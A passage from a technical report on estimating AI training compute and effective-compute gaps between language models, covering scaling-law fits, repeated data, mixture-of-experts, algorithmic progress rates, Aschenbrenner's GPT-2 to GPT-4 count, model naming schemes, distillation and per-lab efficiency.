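| Farseer, coupled | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| SK-Grid, additive | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
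| SK-Grid, coupled | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The step from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 is almost the same under all six fits, even though their optimal ratios differ by a factor of ten or more. The two models have similar ratios, 29 and 46 tokens per parameter, so the error from using a wrong law is about the same for both. Within each Llama family, the parameters grow while the tokens stay fixed, so the size of the step depends on how much of the loss is due to the shortage of parameters under each law. The lowest figures come from the additive fit to Farseer and deserve the least weight, because the coupled formula predicts the same runs better. Without them, the range is 1.1 to 1.3 OOMs for Llama 2 and 1.3 to 1.6 for Llama 3.

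Liu and Gore (2026) expect even less variation. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, they argue that general features of the transformer fix both α and β at one third, and that data and architecture change only A and B. The only remaining unknown would then be the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. The Llama 2 step is 1.24 OOMs if that ratio is 20 and 1.13 if it is 40. Liu and Gore present the fixed exponents as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and they are hard to reconcile with the coupled fits. In the coupled fit to Farseer, the reducible loss falls with model size at an exponent of only about 0.13 when text is plentiful.

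### Repeated text

All these laws count a repeated token as if it were new. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, but that further repeats quickly lose value. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured that value directly by working out how much fresh text would have brought the same model to the same loss as each run with repeats. Their models had 23 million to 361 million parameters and 5 to 300 tokens per parameter.

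A token in the second pass was worth 87 to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300. This number of passes is roughly 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter, and it hardly depends on model size. For GPT-4's reported 46 tokens per parameter, it is about seven.

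The worked example put the upper bound on the effect of GPT-4's repeated tokens at 0.26 OOMs, but these measurements suggest the effect is much smaller. If OpenAI made two passes over 6.5 trillion tokens, the text was worth at least 12.2 trillion fresh tokens, and GPT-4's equivalent falls by at most 0.02 OOMs. Huang and colleagues' fits to a 134M model suggest that four passes are worth 3.0 to 3.9 passes over fresh text. Even at the low end of that range, GPT-4's equivalent falls by 0.1 OOMs.

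Repeating training data slightly narrows the gap between two models of the same family. Both see the same text, but the larger model has fewer distinct tokens per parameter, so repeats lose value sooner for it. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from 15 for a 127M model to about 4 for a 2B model. If Meta had trained Llama 2 on four passes over 500 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion distinct ones, Huang and colleagues' formula implies that the text would have been worth about 1.8 trillion fresh tokens to the 7B model and 1.6 trillion to the 70B model. The equivalent gap would then shrink by 0.07 OOMs.

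Under heavy repetition, discounting the repeated tokens no longer works. About a quarter of Chai and Xiong's repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than the single pass, which no discount can reproduce. Replaying each portion of the text several times in a row did far more harm than going through the whole dataset repeatedly. But they trained without weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small and reduces the harm from repetition, so developers' runs may tolerate more passes.

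### Mixture-of-experts models

The six fits in the table describe dense models, but a mixture-of-experts model can learn more than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. A dense model that matches it when trained on the same text should have at least as many parameters as the mixture-of-experts model has active, because otherwise the extra experts would be doing harm. It should have no more than the mixture-of-experts model has in total, assuming that a parameter used occasionally is worth no more than one used constantly.

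For GPT-4, these bounds are 280 billion and 1.8 trillion parameters. With the replication's coefficients, moving from the lower to the upper bound raises GPT-4's equivalent by 0.8 OOMs, so the step from Llama 2 70B could be between 1.4 and 2.2 OOMs. Using the geometric mean of the bounds, about 710 billion, would add 0.4 OOMs to the lower estimate. In the example described earlier, Gundlach and colleagues give mixture-of-experts designs a constant twofold gain in compute efficiency over an ordinary transformer, which is 0.3 OOMs and corresponds to a dense GPT-4 of about 520 billion parameters. Adding 0.3 to 0.4 OOMs is a reasonable guess, but it rests on an illustrative figure and a midpoint, and the true value depends on details that OpenAI hasn't published.

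Whether a sparse model looks overtrained also depends on whether we count its active or total parameters. Huang and colleagues report a median of 1,640 tokens per active parameter for mixture-of-experts models, but the median per total parameter would be much lower. GPT-4 has 46 tokens per active parameter, which is above the 20-token rule, and 7 per total parameter, which is below it. At 520 billion parameters, it would have 25 tokens per parameter, close to the optimum.

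The worked example put the benefit of the extra experts in the multiplier m, and it should be counted only there. A published estimate of algorithmic progress may already include the gain from mixture-of-experts designs, so a forecaster who uses such an estimate should keep N at the number of active parameters and not adjust further for the extra experts.

### Which errors cancel and how wide a range to report

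Huang and colleagues write that a scaling law's coefficients are specific to one series of model shapes, dataset, tokeniser, optimiser and tuning method, and that a new model family needs a new fit. Two models from the same family therefore share the same unknown coefficients, but errors in those coefficients cancel only if the models also have similar ratios of tokens to parameters. If one model is far more overtrained than the other, an error in A or B changes the two losses by different factors. Models from different families can also have different coefficients.

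The ranges below are judgements based on the spread between the six fits, and cover only the uncertainty from the scaling law.

| Comparison | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Same family, same tokens per parameter | Physical gap | ±0.1 OOMs |
| Same family, same text, both models below about 500 tokens per parameter | Equivalent gap, replication's coefficients | ±0.2 OOMs |
| Same family, same text, smaller model above about 1,000 tokens per parameter | Equivalent gap, replication's coefficients | ±0.3 OOMs |
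| Different families, both dense, ratios within a factor of three | Equivalent gap, replication's coefficients | ±0.2 OOMs, before any difference in recipe |
| Dense model to mixture-of-experts model | Equivalent gap with active parameters | As for dense models, plus 0 to 0.8 OOMs upwards |

The conversion needs no separate adjustment for repeated text if the developer made no more than about four passes over the data. It also needs none for mixture-of-experts designs when both models have a similar share of active parameters, because both then gain about equally from the design.

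Meta published N and D for Llama 2 7B and 70B, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the scaling law, and a forecaster can report a gap of 1.3 OOMs with a range of 1.1 to 1.5. For Llama 3, the gap is 1.4 OOMs with a range of 1.1 to 1.7. The physical gap, 1.0 OOMs for Llama 2 and 0.9 for Llama 3, is worth reporting too because it doesn't depend on any law. For the step from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4, GPT-4's compute is uncertain by 0.3 OOMs, more than the 0.2 from the law. If the two errors are independent, they combine to about 0.4, which gives a range of 1.0 to 1.8 OOMs without accounting for GPT-4's experts.

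## Adding progress in algorithms and data

A model trained in 2022 usually outperforms a 2020 model with the same parameters, tokens and FLOP, because its developers had better methods and better data. The multiplier m adjusts the later model's compute upward to account for this. Most estimates put the improvement at 2x to 4x a year, and forecasters often use 3x, or about 0.5 OOMs. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, that rate adds 1.1 to 1.3 OOMs to a physical compute gap of 1.8 OOMs.

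### How Ho and colleagues measured the yearly rate

Ho and colleagues collected the loss, date, number of parameters (N) and amount of training text (D) for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. The losses were measured on three standard test texts, two drawn from Wikipedia and one from newspaper articles. Their version of the scaling law uses effective parameters and effective data, and it attributes any improvement that N and D can't explain to the date.

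In the preferred fit, the natural log of effective parameters grows by 0.06 a year and that of effective data by 0.90, so the log of effective compute grows by 0.96. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every ln(2)/0.96 = 0.72 years, or just under nine months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The median corresponds to a gain of 2.7x a year (0.43 OOMs), and the interval to gains of 1.8x to 6.3x.

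The fit can't separate the two kinds of progress. When one rate comes out higher, the other comes out lower, and only their sum differs significantly from zero. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that nearly all the progress came from learning more per token, although the two rates imply this if taken literally. A forecaster should apply the combined rate to compute and not use the separate rates to adjust N and D.

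The result doesn't depend much on the exact formula. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a median of 7.8 months, though with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, not later fine-tuning or better prompting. It also can't separate the effect of better text from that of better use of the same text, which is an advantage for the conversion because m should include both.

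Compounding the rate over many years is riskier. From 2014 to 2023 it implies a gain of 22,000x, or 4.3 OOMs, but Ho and colleagues note that nothing in their dataset directly shows a gain of even 10,000x. Budgets grew while methods improved, so their effects are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the total about tenfold. The yearly rate would then be about 2.2x, so a large error in the total changes the yearly rate only moderately.

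### Later estimates

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year and attributes the range to a 2024 study. The range nearly matches Ho and colleagues' interval, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) arrives at 3.5x a year from different data. It uses time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. In logarithms, the calculation is

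algorithmic progress = (growth of the time horizon ÷ elasticity) − growth of physical compute.

The elasticity is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when a developer uses 1% more compute with the same recipe. Dividing the growth of the horizon by the elasticity gives the growth of effective compute, and subtracting the growth of physical compute leaves the part due to better methods. This estimate includes post-training, which Ho and colleagues left out. Its weakness is that the elasticity comes from only two model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

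*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and measures progress on that scale. Its estimates are higher than the earlier ones but, according to the paper, broadly consistent with them. One calculation in its appendix gives a range of 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x, but the paper calls that result unreliable.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a rate of progress of 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. The main estimate measures the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. For a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, that compute fell 3.2x a year after an adjustment for cheaper hardware. The other three estimates concern training and come from earlier studies, so the pooled rate isn't independent of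 those studies.

| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Factor per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on three test texts | 2.7x (1.8x to 6.3x) | 0.43 (0.25 to 0.80) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, relative to an LSTM | 2.1x | 0.32 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | METR's time horizon | 3.5x | 0.54 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly a GPQA Diamond score | 2.5x (1.5x to 7.5x) | 0.40 (0.18 to 0.88) |

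The central estimates are closer together than you would expect from the uncertainty in each one. They support 3x a year as a round number, though this is perhaps slightly high for pre-training alone.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

"Algorithmic progress" can refer to two rates. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an old model's performance falls. Frontier progress is how quickly new methods improve the largest runs, at performance levels nobody has reached. The two rates would match only if every improvement helped equally at all scales.

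Catch-up rates depend heavily on which older model is the target. In a side calculation, Ho and colleagues compared the training compute of later models that matched each of three earlier ones. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, a 4.1x reduction per year. For Gopher it halved every 6.9 months (3.3x per year), and for Megatron-LM, a 2019 model from Nvidia, every 14.9 months (1.7x per year). They didn't rely on these figures because each comparison had few models with known compute.

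A developer that is catching up has advantages over the leader. It can train on text written by the stronger model, and its own 6ND estimate doesn't include the compute used to produce that text. It also knows which tests it has to match and can choose its data accordingly. Other gains depend on scale. Ho and colleagues expect some tricks, such as particular tokenisers or training settings, to lose their value in larger runs, while some recent methods may do nothing for small models. They found no compelling evidence that very small models trained with every modern method could match much larger ones.

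Overtraining makes catch-up rates still harder to interpret. Meta released Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B nine months apart, and the two models score about the same on MMLU. Comparing their physical compute implies that Meta's methods improved by only 1.2x a year, while comparing their compute-optimal equivalents implies 12x a year. Neither figure is a good estimate of general progress, since both come from a single test.

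Price cuts give even higher rates. According to Situational Awareness, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash performed close to the level of the original GPT-4 about a year later, at a price 57 to 85 times lower. But price also reflects better chips, the seller's margin, and the cost of running the model, which developers deliberately reduce by using extra training compute. Price can therefore fall far more than training compute, so a forecaster shouldn't use the price drop as m.

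The frontier rate applies to the step from one leading model to the next. Catch-up rates are useful for other questions, such as how soon a smaller company could afford to train a model as good as GPT-4.

### Gains that grow with scale

Applying a constant yearly rate means assuming that a new method saves the same fraction of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing modern components from a small transformer one at a time, including its activation functions, normalisation and optimiser. Most of these components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the move from LSTM to transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the individual savings gives 21.7. The improvements partly overlap, so a forecaster who multiplies the gains claimed in separate papers will get too high a total.

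At that scale, the gains are nowhere near 22,000x. Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the difference by two changes whose benefit grows with compute. They extrapolated these to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to an early transformer | 352x | 2.5 |
| Rebalancing parameters and tokens | 3.7x | 0.6 |
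| All the smaller changes together | 2.6x | 0.4 |
| Total | 3,360x | 3.5 |

For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only about 20x.

The 352x is the least certain number in the table, because it is extrapolated from very small models. Ho and colleagues put the gain from the transformer at only 7.2x, with an interval of 3.3x to 45.7x. They modelled it as a fixed percentage cut in the reducible loss, which largely prevents the estimated gain from growing with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two architectures' scaling exponents by 25% up or down, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total. They also concede that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

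If the advantage of new methods grows with compute, part of the yearly rate of progress comes from growing budgets. Suppose a method's advantage over the old one doubles whenever compute grows tenfold. Notable models' compute has grown about 4.1x a year, or 0.61 orders of magnitude, so the measured advantage would grow by 2^0.61, or 1.5x a year, without any new ideas. That part of the progress would stop if budgets stopped growing, and a developer with a small budget would never have benefited from it.

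The choice of reference recipe matters even more when comparing two particular models. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are both transformers, so the 2.5 OOMs from replacing the LSTM with the transformer are not part of the difference between them. But a rate estimated over 2012 to 2023 includes that gain and spreads it evenly over the years. Without it, the remaining factors in Gundlach and colleagues' table multiply to 3.7 × 2.6 = 9.6x, or 1.0 OOM, for all the progress from an early transformer to the recipes of 2023.

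### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The yearly rate works well for comparing GPT-3 and GPT-4, because the same company trained them a few years apart. Meta released Llama 2 70B after GPT-4, so a multiplier that depends only on the date would wrongly credit Llama 2 with better algorithms and data than GPT-4.

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and released GPT-4 in March 2023, 2.8 years later. It had finished pre-training GPT-4 in August 2022, however, and later discoveries couldn't have improved that run, which shortens the interval to about 2.25 years. At 3x a year, or 0.48 OOMs:

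2.25 × 0.48 = 1.1 OOMs

2.8 × 0.48 = 1.3 OOMs.

Adding the physical compute gap of 1.8 OOMs gives a total of 2.9 to 3.1 OOMs. Measured against GPT-3's recipe, GPT-4 therefore has roughly a thousand times as much effective compute as GPT-3, although OpenAI used only about 67 times as many FLOP to train it.

The 1.0 OOM left in Gundlach and colleagues' table is an approximate check on the algorithmic part. GPT-3's developers followed Kaplan's rule, so the early transformer in that table is a fair stand-in for GPT-3. The table probably overstates some of the gains, since GPT-3 already used several of the smaller improvements. It also omits gains of up to 3x from better datasets and about 1.7x from better tokenisers, which Gundlach and colleagues cite but considered too uncertain to include. Including both would add at most 0.7 OOMs, since improvements overlap. Any list like this also leaves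 out OpenAI's unpublished methods.

Situational Awareness offers another check, based on prices. At release, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens, and GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. If the price of running a model is proportional to its parameters, GPT-4 was about as large as GPT-3. Under Chinchilla's rule, parameters should have grown by half as many OOMs as effective compute. The argument is that, since they didn't grow, better algorithms must have supplied the other half of the OOMs of effective compute. With a physical gap of 1.8 OOMs, the algorithmic part would also be 1.8 OOMs. The essay itself calls this calculation naive. The calculation ignores cheaper chips and changes in profit margins, and the leaked figures give GPT-4 60% more active parameters than GPT-3.

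The yearly rate adds more uncertainty than the dates do. Ho and colleagues' interval of 1.8x to 6.3x a year gives an algorithmic gain of 0.6 to 2.2 OOMs. If this error is independent of the 0.3 OOMs of uncertainty in physical compute, the total effective-compute gap is about 3.0 OOMs, with a range of 2.3 to 4.0. The lower half of that range is more likely, because the historical rate includes some of the gain from the transformer, which GPT-3 already used.

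### Counting rebalancing only once

The balance factors of GPT-3 and GPT-4 are 0.61 and 0.91, so the balance term between them is log10(0.91/0.61) = 0.17 OOMs. Whether to add this term depends on how the estimate of m treats rebalancing.

Most historical estimates compare the total compute that old and new models needed for the same performance. A better split between parameters and tokens reduces that total, so the estimated rates of progress already include this gain. Gundlach and colleagues' table lists the gain in its own row, and it makes up more than half of the progress from the early transformer to 2023. The time-horizon estimate also compares total compute, so its 3.5x includes any rebalancing during the years it covers.

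It is less clear whether Ho and colleagues' rate includes the gain from rebalancing. Their formula contains N and D separately, so an undertrained model's higher loss should show up in the token term rather than the date term, and their rate should leave out most of the gain. But the separation is imperfect. Their fitted exponents for parameters and data are 0.068 and 0.040, far below the 0.35 and 0.37 of the Chinchilla replication, so the date term may have absorbed some of the gain. A forecaster who uses their 2.7x a year could defend adding the 0.17 OOMs for this pair. The round figure of 3x also draws on estimates that include rebalancing, so it is safer to treat that figure as already including the gain.

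The next table shows two correct ways to do the sum and the common mistake, with 1.2 OOMs as the midpoint for algorithmic progress.

| Term (OOMs) | Rebalancing left inside m | Rebalancing taken out of m | Counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Balance | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Algorithms and data | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The third column's effective compute is about three times too high. It adds a gain that m already includes, and it uses the general figure of 0.5 OOMs for "Chinchilla scaling", when the figure calculated from the two models' own parameters and tokens is less than 0.2.

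The same rule applies to every improvement in the historical trend, including mixture-of-experts designs. A separate term is justified only for a gain that the estimate of m leaves out.

### Aschenbrenner's count from GPT-2 to GPT-4

The best-known calculation of this kind is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and the author of Situational Awareness. He puts the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute and expects a similar jump in the four years after GPT-4. Most of his terms hold up:

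| Term | Aschenbrenner (OOMs) | Check (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute, GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about 2 | 1.9 |
| Physical compute, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 1.5 to 2 | 1.8 |
| Algorithms, GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 1 to 2 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 4.8 to 5.0 |

The physical compute figures come from Epoch AI's estimates, and the one for GPT-2 is the least reliable. Aschenbrenner gives it as 4 × 10^21 FLOP. By the 6ND rule, a model with 1.5 billion parameters would need about 440 billion training tokens to use that much compute, more than OpenAI used for the much larger GPT-3. OpenAI never published how long it trained GPT-2. If the true figure was nearer 10^21 FLOP, the physical gap would be 0.6 OOMs wider and the total gap would be about 5.5 OOMs, still within his range.

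He first estimates algorithmic progress at 0.5 OOMs a year over the four years between the releases, which gives 2 OOMs. He then notes that GPT-3 was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2 and that OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 in 2022, which leaves closer to two years of progress, or 1 OOM. The second argument is better, so the lower half of his range of 1 to 2 OOMs is more plausible than the upper half. He cites the gain from Chinchilla's rule as one piece of evidence for that range, so adding it to his total would count it twice.

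His third category, "unhobbling", is more controversial. It covers techniques that make an existing model more useful, such as fine-tuning on human feedback, letting the model reason step by step, and giving it tools. He leaves these gains out of the 4.5 to 6 OOMs and admits they are hard to put on the same scale. He still judges them roughly as large as the gains from compute and algorithms, and his forecast relies on further gains from unhobbling.

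Critics object that an OOM of unhobbling has no clear meaning. An OOM of physical compute is ten times as many FLOP, and an OOM of algorithmic progress is a tenfold reduction in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Unhobbling has no common measure because its value in compute varies widely from task to task. Aschenbrenner cites an experiment in which people rated a small model fine-tuned on human feedback as highly as an untuned model more than 100 times larger. He credits step-by-step reasoning with the equivalent of more than 10 times the compute on mathematics problems, and cites a survey that found gains of 5x to 30x on many benchmarks from tools and similar techniques. None of these techniques would make the original model better at predicting ordinary text, so they produce no gain when progress is measured by loss.

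Despite this objection, the gains can be large. On a set of METR's tasks, the base version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time, the released version 20%, and a later version with better post-training and tools nearly 40%, all from the same pre-training run. A forecaster could convert that improvement into orders of magnitude by asking how much more pre-training would have raised the base model's score from 5% to 40%. The answer would apply only to those tasks. To add it to the other terms, the forecaster would also have to measure the gains from compute and algorithms on the same tasks, whereas Aschenbrenner's algorithmic term rests largely on loss and image classification. Some of these techniques also use extra compute every time the model runs, which training FLOP doesn't include. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in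 pre-training compute, at a substantially higher running cost.

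## Comparing models across laboratories and naming schemes

Readers can rarely infer a model's training compute from its name. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a higher number than GPT-4.5 but probably trained it with less compute. A size label such as "70B" gives at most the parameter count (N) in the compute estimate 6ND, and a tier name such as Anthropic's Opus gives neither N nor the number of training tokens (D).

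### Version numbers: GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's version numbers used to be a fair guide to training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), each whole number brought roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. A half step should then mean about 10 times the compute, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, fits that pattern. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes an OpenAI system architect who said the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to train across several clusters because no single cluster had enough compute.

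OpenAI didn't say how large the model is, as Fortune (2025) reported at its launch, so the best estimate comes from the hardware. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that followed the A100, for 90 to 165 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the two ends of the range are

40,000 × 90 × 86,400 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

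100,000 × 165 × 86,400 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 = 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The middle of that range, about 2.6 × 10^26, is 12 times GPT-4's compute, or 1.1 OOMs more. Epoch AI's table of large models lists 6.4 × 10^25, but Epoch inferred that figure from benchmark scores. Using it would make the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 only 0.5 OOMs.

The pattern broke with GPT-5 in August 2025. On the old trend, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5's, though it gives no figure and OpenAI has published none.

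Epoch's explanation is that post-training had become the better investment. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models changed the returns, so that tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, which costs far more. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough because it rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

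OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch argues that the company lacked the time. Post-training on this scale takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive with a large model, and someone must first design the training problems. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI probably didn't save compute overall, since its spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The saving applies only to the final training run, which is what C measures.

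Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the physical term in the conversion is therefore negative, even though GPT-5 is better at many tasks. The multiplier m has to make up the difference, and some of the improvement comes from extra compute each time the model runs. A forecaster who relied on the version number would put GPT-5's physical compute 2 OOMs above GPT-4's. If Epoch is right about GPT-5 and the hardware range for GPT-4.5 is correct, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is at most 1.4 OOMs.

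One name can also cover several models. OpenAI's roadmap of February 2025, which Alan Thompson (2024) reproduces on a page about GPT-4.5, described GPT-5 as a system that would combine several of the company's technologies, including its reasoning model o3. Anyone giving a figure for "GPT-5" should therefore specify which model in the system it refers to. In *GPT-5*, Thompson, an analyst who compiles estimates for undisclosed models, gives the size as roughly 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters. That range leaves 1 OOM of uncertainty in the parameter count, and estimating training compute also requires guessing the number of tokens.

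A new version number doesn't always mean a new pre-training run. According to Thompson, xAI's chief executive said in November 2025 that Grok-3 and Grok-4 are both based on a model with 3 trillion parameters. xAI had presented Grok-4 as a post-training upgrade. If the two share a pre-training run, the step between them involves no additional pre-training compute and consists entirely of post-training.

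Epoch AI expected compute to rise above GPT-4.5's level again with GPT-6, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total and could no longer grow cheaply. One estimate put that growth at tenfold every four months.

### Size labels

Even for dense models such as Meta's two 70B versions, the label leaves out D. For mixture-of-experts models, developers also disagree on which N to put in the name. "Mixtral 8x7B", from the French company Mistral, suggests 56 billion parameters, but the total is lower because the experts share some of them. The *Models Table*, Thompson's list of more than 800 language models, gives 46.7 billion, which is the total and not the active count. Alibaba includes both the total and active counts, 235 billion and 22 billion, in the name Qwen3-235B-A22B. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has no size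 in its name.

The next table compares the last two with Llama 3 70B.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | 6ND, active (FLOP) | 6ND, total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70B | 70B | 15T | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B | 22B | 36T | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 685B | 37B | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.1 × 10^25 |

Both mixture-of-experts models took less compute to train than Llama 3 70B. Calculating their compute from total parameters would make it appear that they had taken eight to ten times as much, and would wrongly put both above the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act. This is an easy mistake to make with the *Models Table*, because it lists total parameters for such models.

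### Tier names

Anthropic names its models by tier, and within one generation, Opus is larger than Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute and Claude Sonnet 4 used 5.0 × 10^25, a gap of 0.5 OOMs. It labels both estimates speculative, and its range for Opus 4 starts at 5 × 10^25, so the true gap could be close to zero.

A newer model from a lower tier can take more training compute than an older model from a higher one. Epoch lists Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10^25. It inferred both numbers from benchmark scores, so the difference may only mean that Sonnet had a better training recipe. The cost of training is more direct evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch derives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude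 3.7 Sonnet from a similar statement about that model. If the same range applied to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it would include the estimate for Claude 3 Opus, so nobody outside Anthropic can say which of the two took more compute.

Anthropic has since added the names Fable and Mythos. The *Models Table* gives 10 trillion total parameters for Claude Mythos Preview, twice its figure for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. These are one analyst's estimates, and a forecaster can't calculate compute from them without the number of active parameters and a token count. A forecaster also can't get a value for C from the name Fable alone.

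### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to match a larger one, the teacher. Erdil describes a simple version, in which the student learns from text the teacher generates, and more complex versions that use the teacher's internal values, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token. The student's 6ND excludes all the compute the developer used on the teacher.

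The missing part can be larger than the part that 6ND counts. With a 405B teacher and an 8B student, writing each token (2 FLOP per parameter) takes 17 times as much compute as training on it (6 per parameter). Suppose a developer trains an 8B model on 15 trillion tokens and has Llama 3 405B write a tenth of them. There are three possible totals:

| What the total includes | FLOP | OOMs above the student alone |
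|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0 |
| Student's training and the teacher's writing | 1.9 × 10^24 | 0.4 |
| Both, plus the teacher's training | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 |

Which items to count depends on the question. A company that already has access to the teacher would pay for only the first two. A forecaster who wants to know how much compute it took to first reach a capability should include the teacher's training, because the student couldn't have existed without it. Epoch AI leaves open whether a smaller model's total should also include the model that wrote its training text. There is no accepted rule for dividing a teacher's compute among several students.

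Whatever the choice, a distilled model's efficiency counts as catch-up progress and shouldn't go into a forecast of the frontier.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a model was distilled. In December 2024, Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both probably been distilled, but Amodei has said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* says OpenAI used GPT-4.5 internally to help train other models long before its release. If GPT-5 was one of them, some of GPT-4.5's compute contributed to GPT-5 without being counted in GPT-5's total.

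### Do some laboratories get more from the same compute?

When two models come from different laboratories, m should include any difference in how well the laboratories use compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure that difference. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each model, they recorded 6ND and the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They left out reasoning models because the dataset doesn't cover the compute those models use while answering.

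Their regression is

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β × log10(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder,

where y is the score after a correction for random guessing. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%. The period effect is the same for all models released in one of three periods. The developer effect is the same for all models from one company, and the remainder is specific to each model.

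The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. Any other effect of size δ is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/0.79). The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.69 relative to October 2022 to September 2023, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5. The regression splits m into progress shared by the whole field, a company's own advantage and the peculiarities of a single model.

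The shared progress of 7.5x is about 3.5x a year, since the midpoints of the two periods are 1.6 years apart. That agrees well with other estimates of algorithmic progress. Relative to small developers, the developer effects range from 2.3x for DeepSeek to about 61x for Microsoft and Nvidia. Models from the same company differ almost as much. After the regression controls for company and period, models at the 90th percentile still get 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th.

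Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They get this by breaking down the scores of the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5. Compute accounts for 77% of the first score and 88% of the second. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, while the developer explains 14% and the individual model 47%. They conclude that leading developers advance mainly by using more compute, and that proprietary methods matter more for making small models efficient.

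### The 5,000-fold growth in frontier compute

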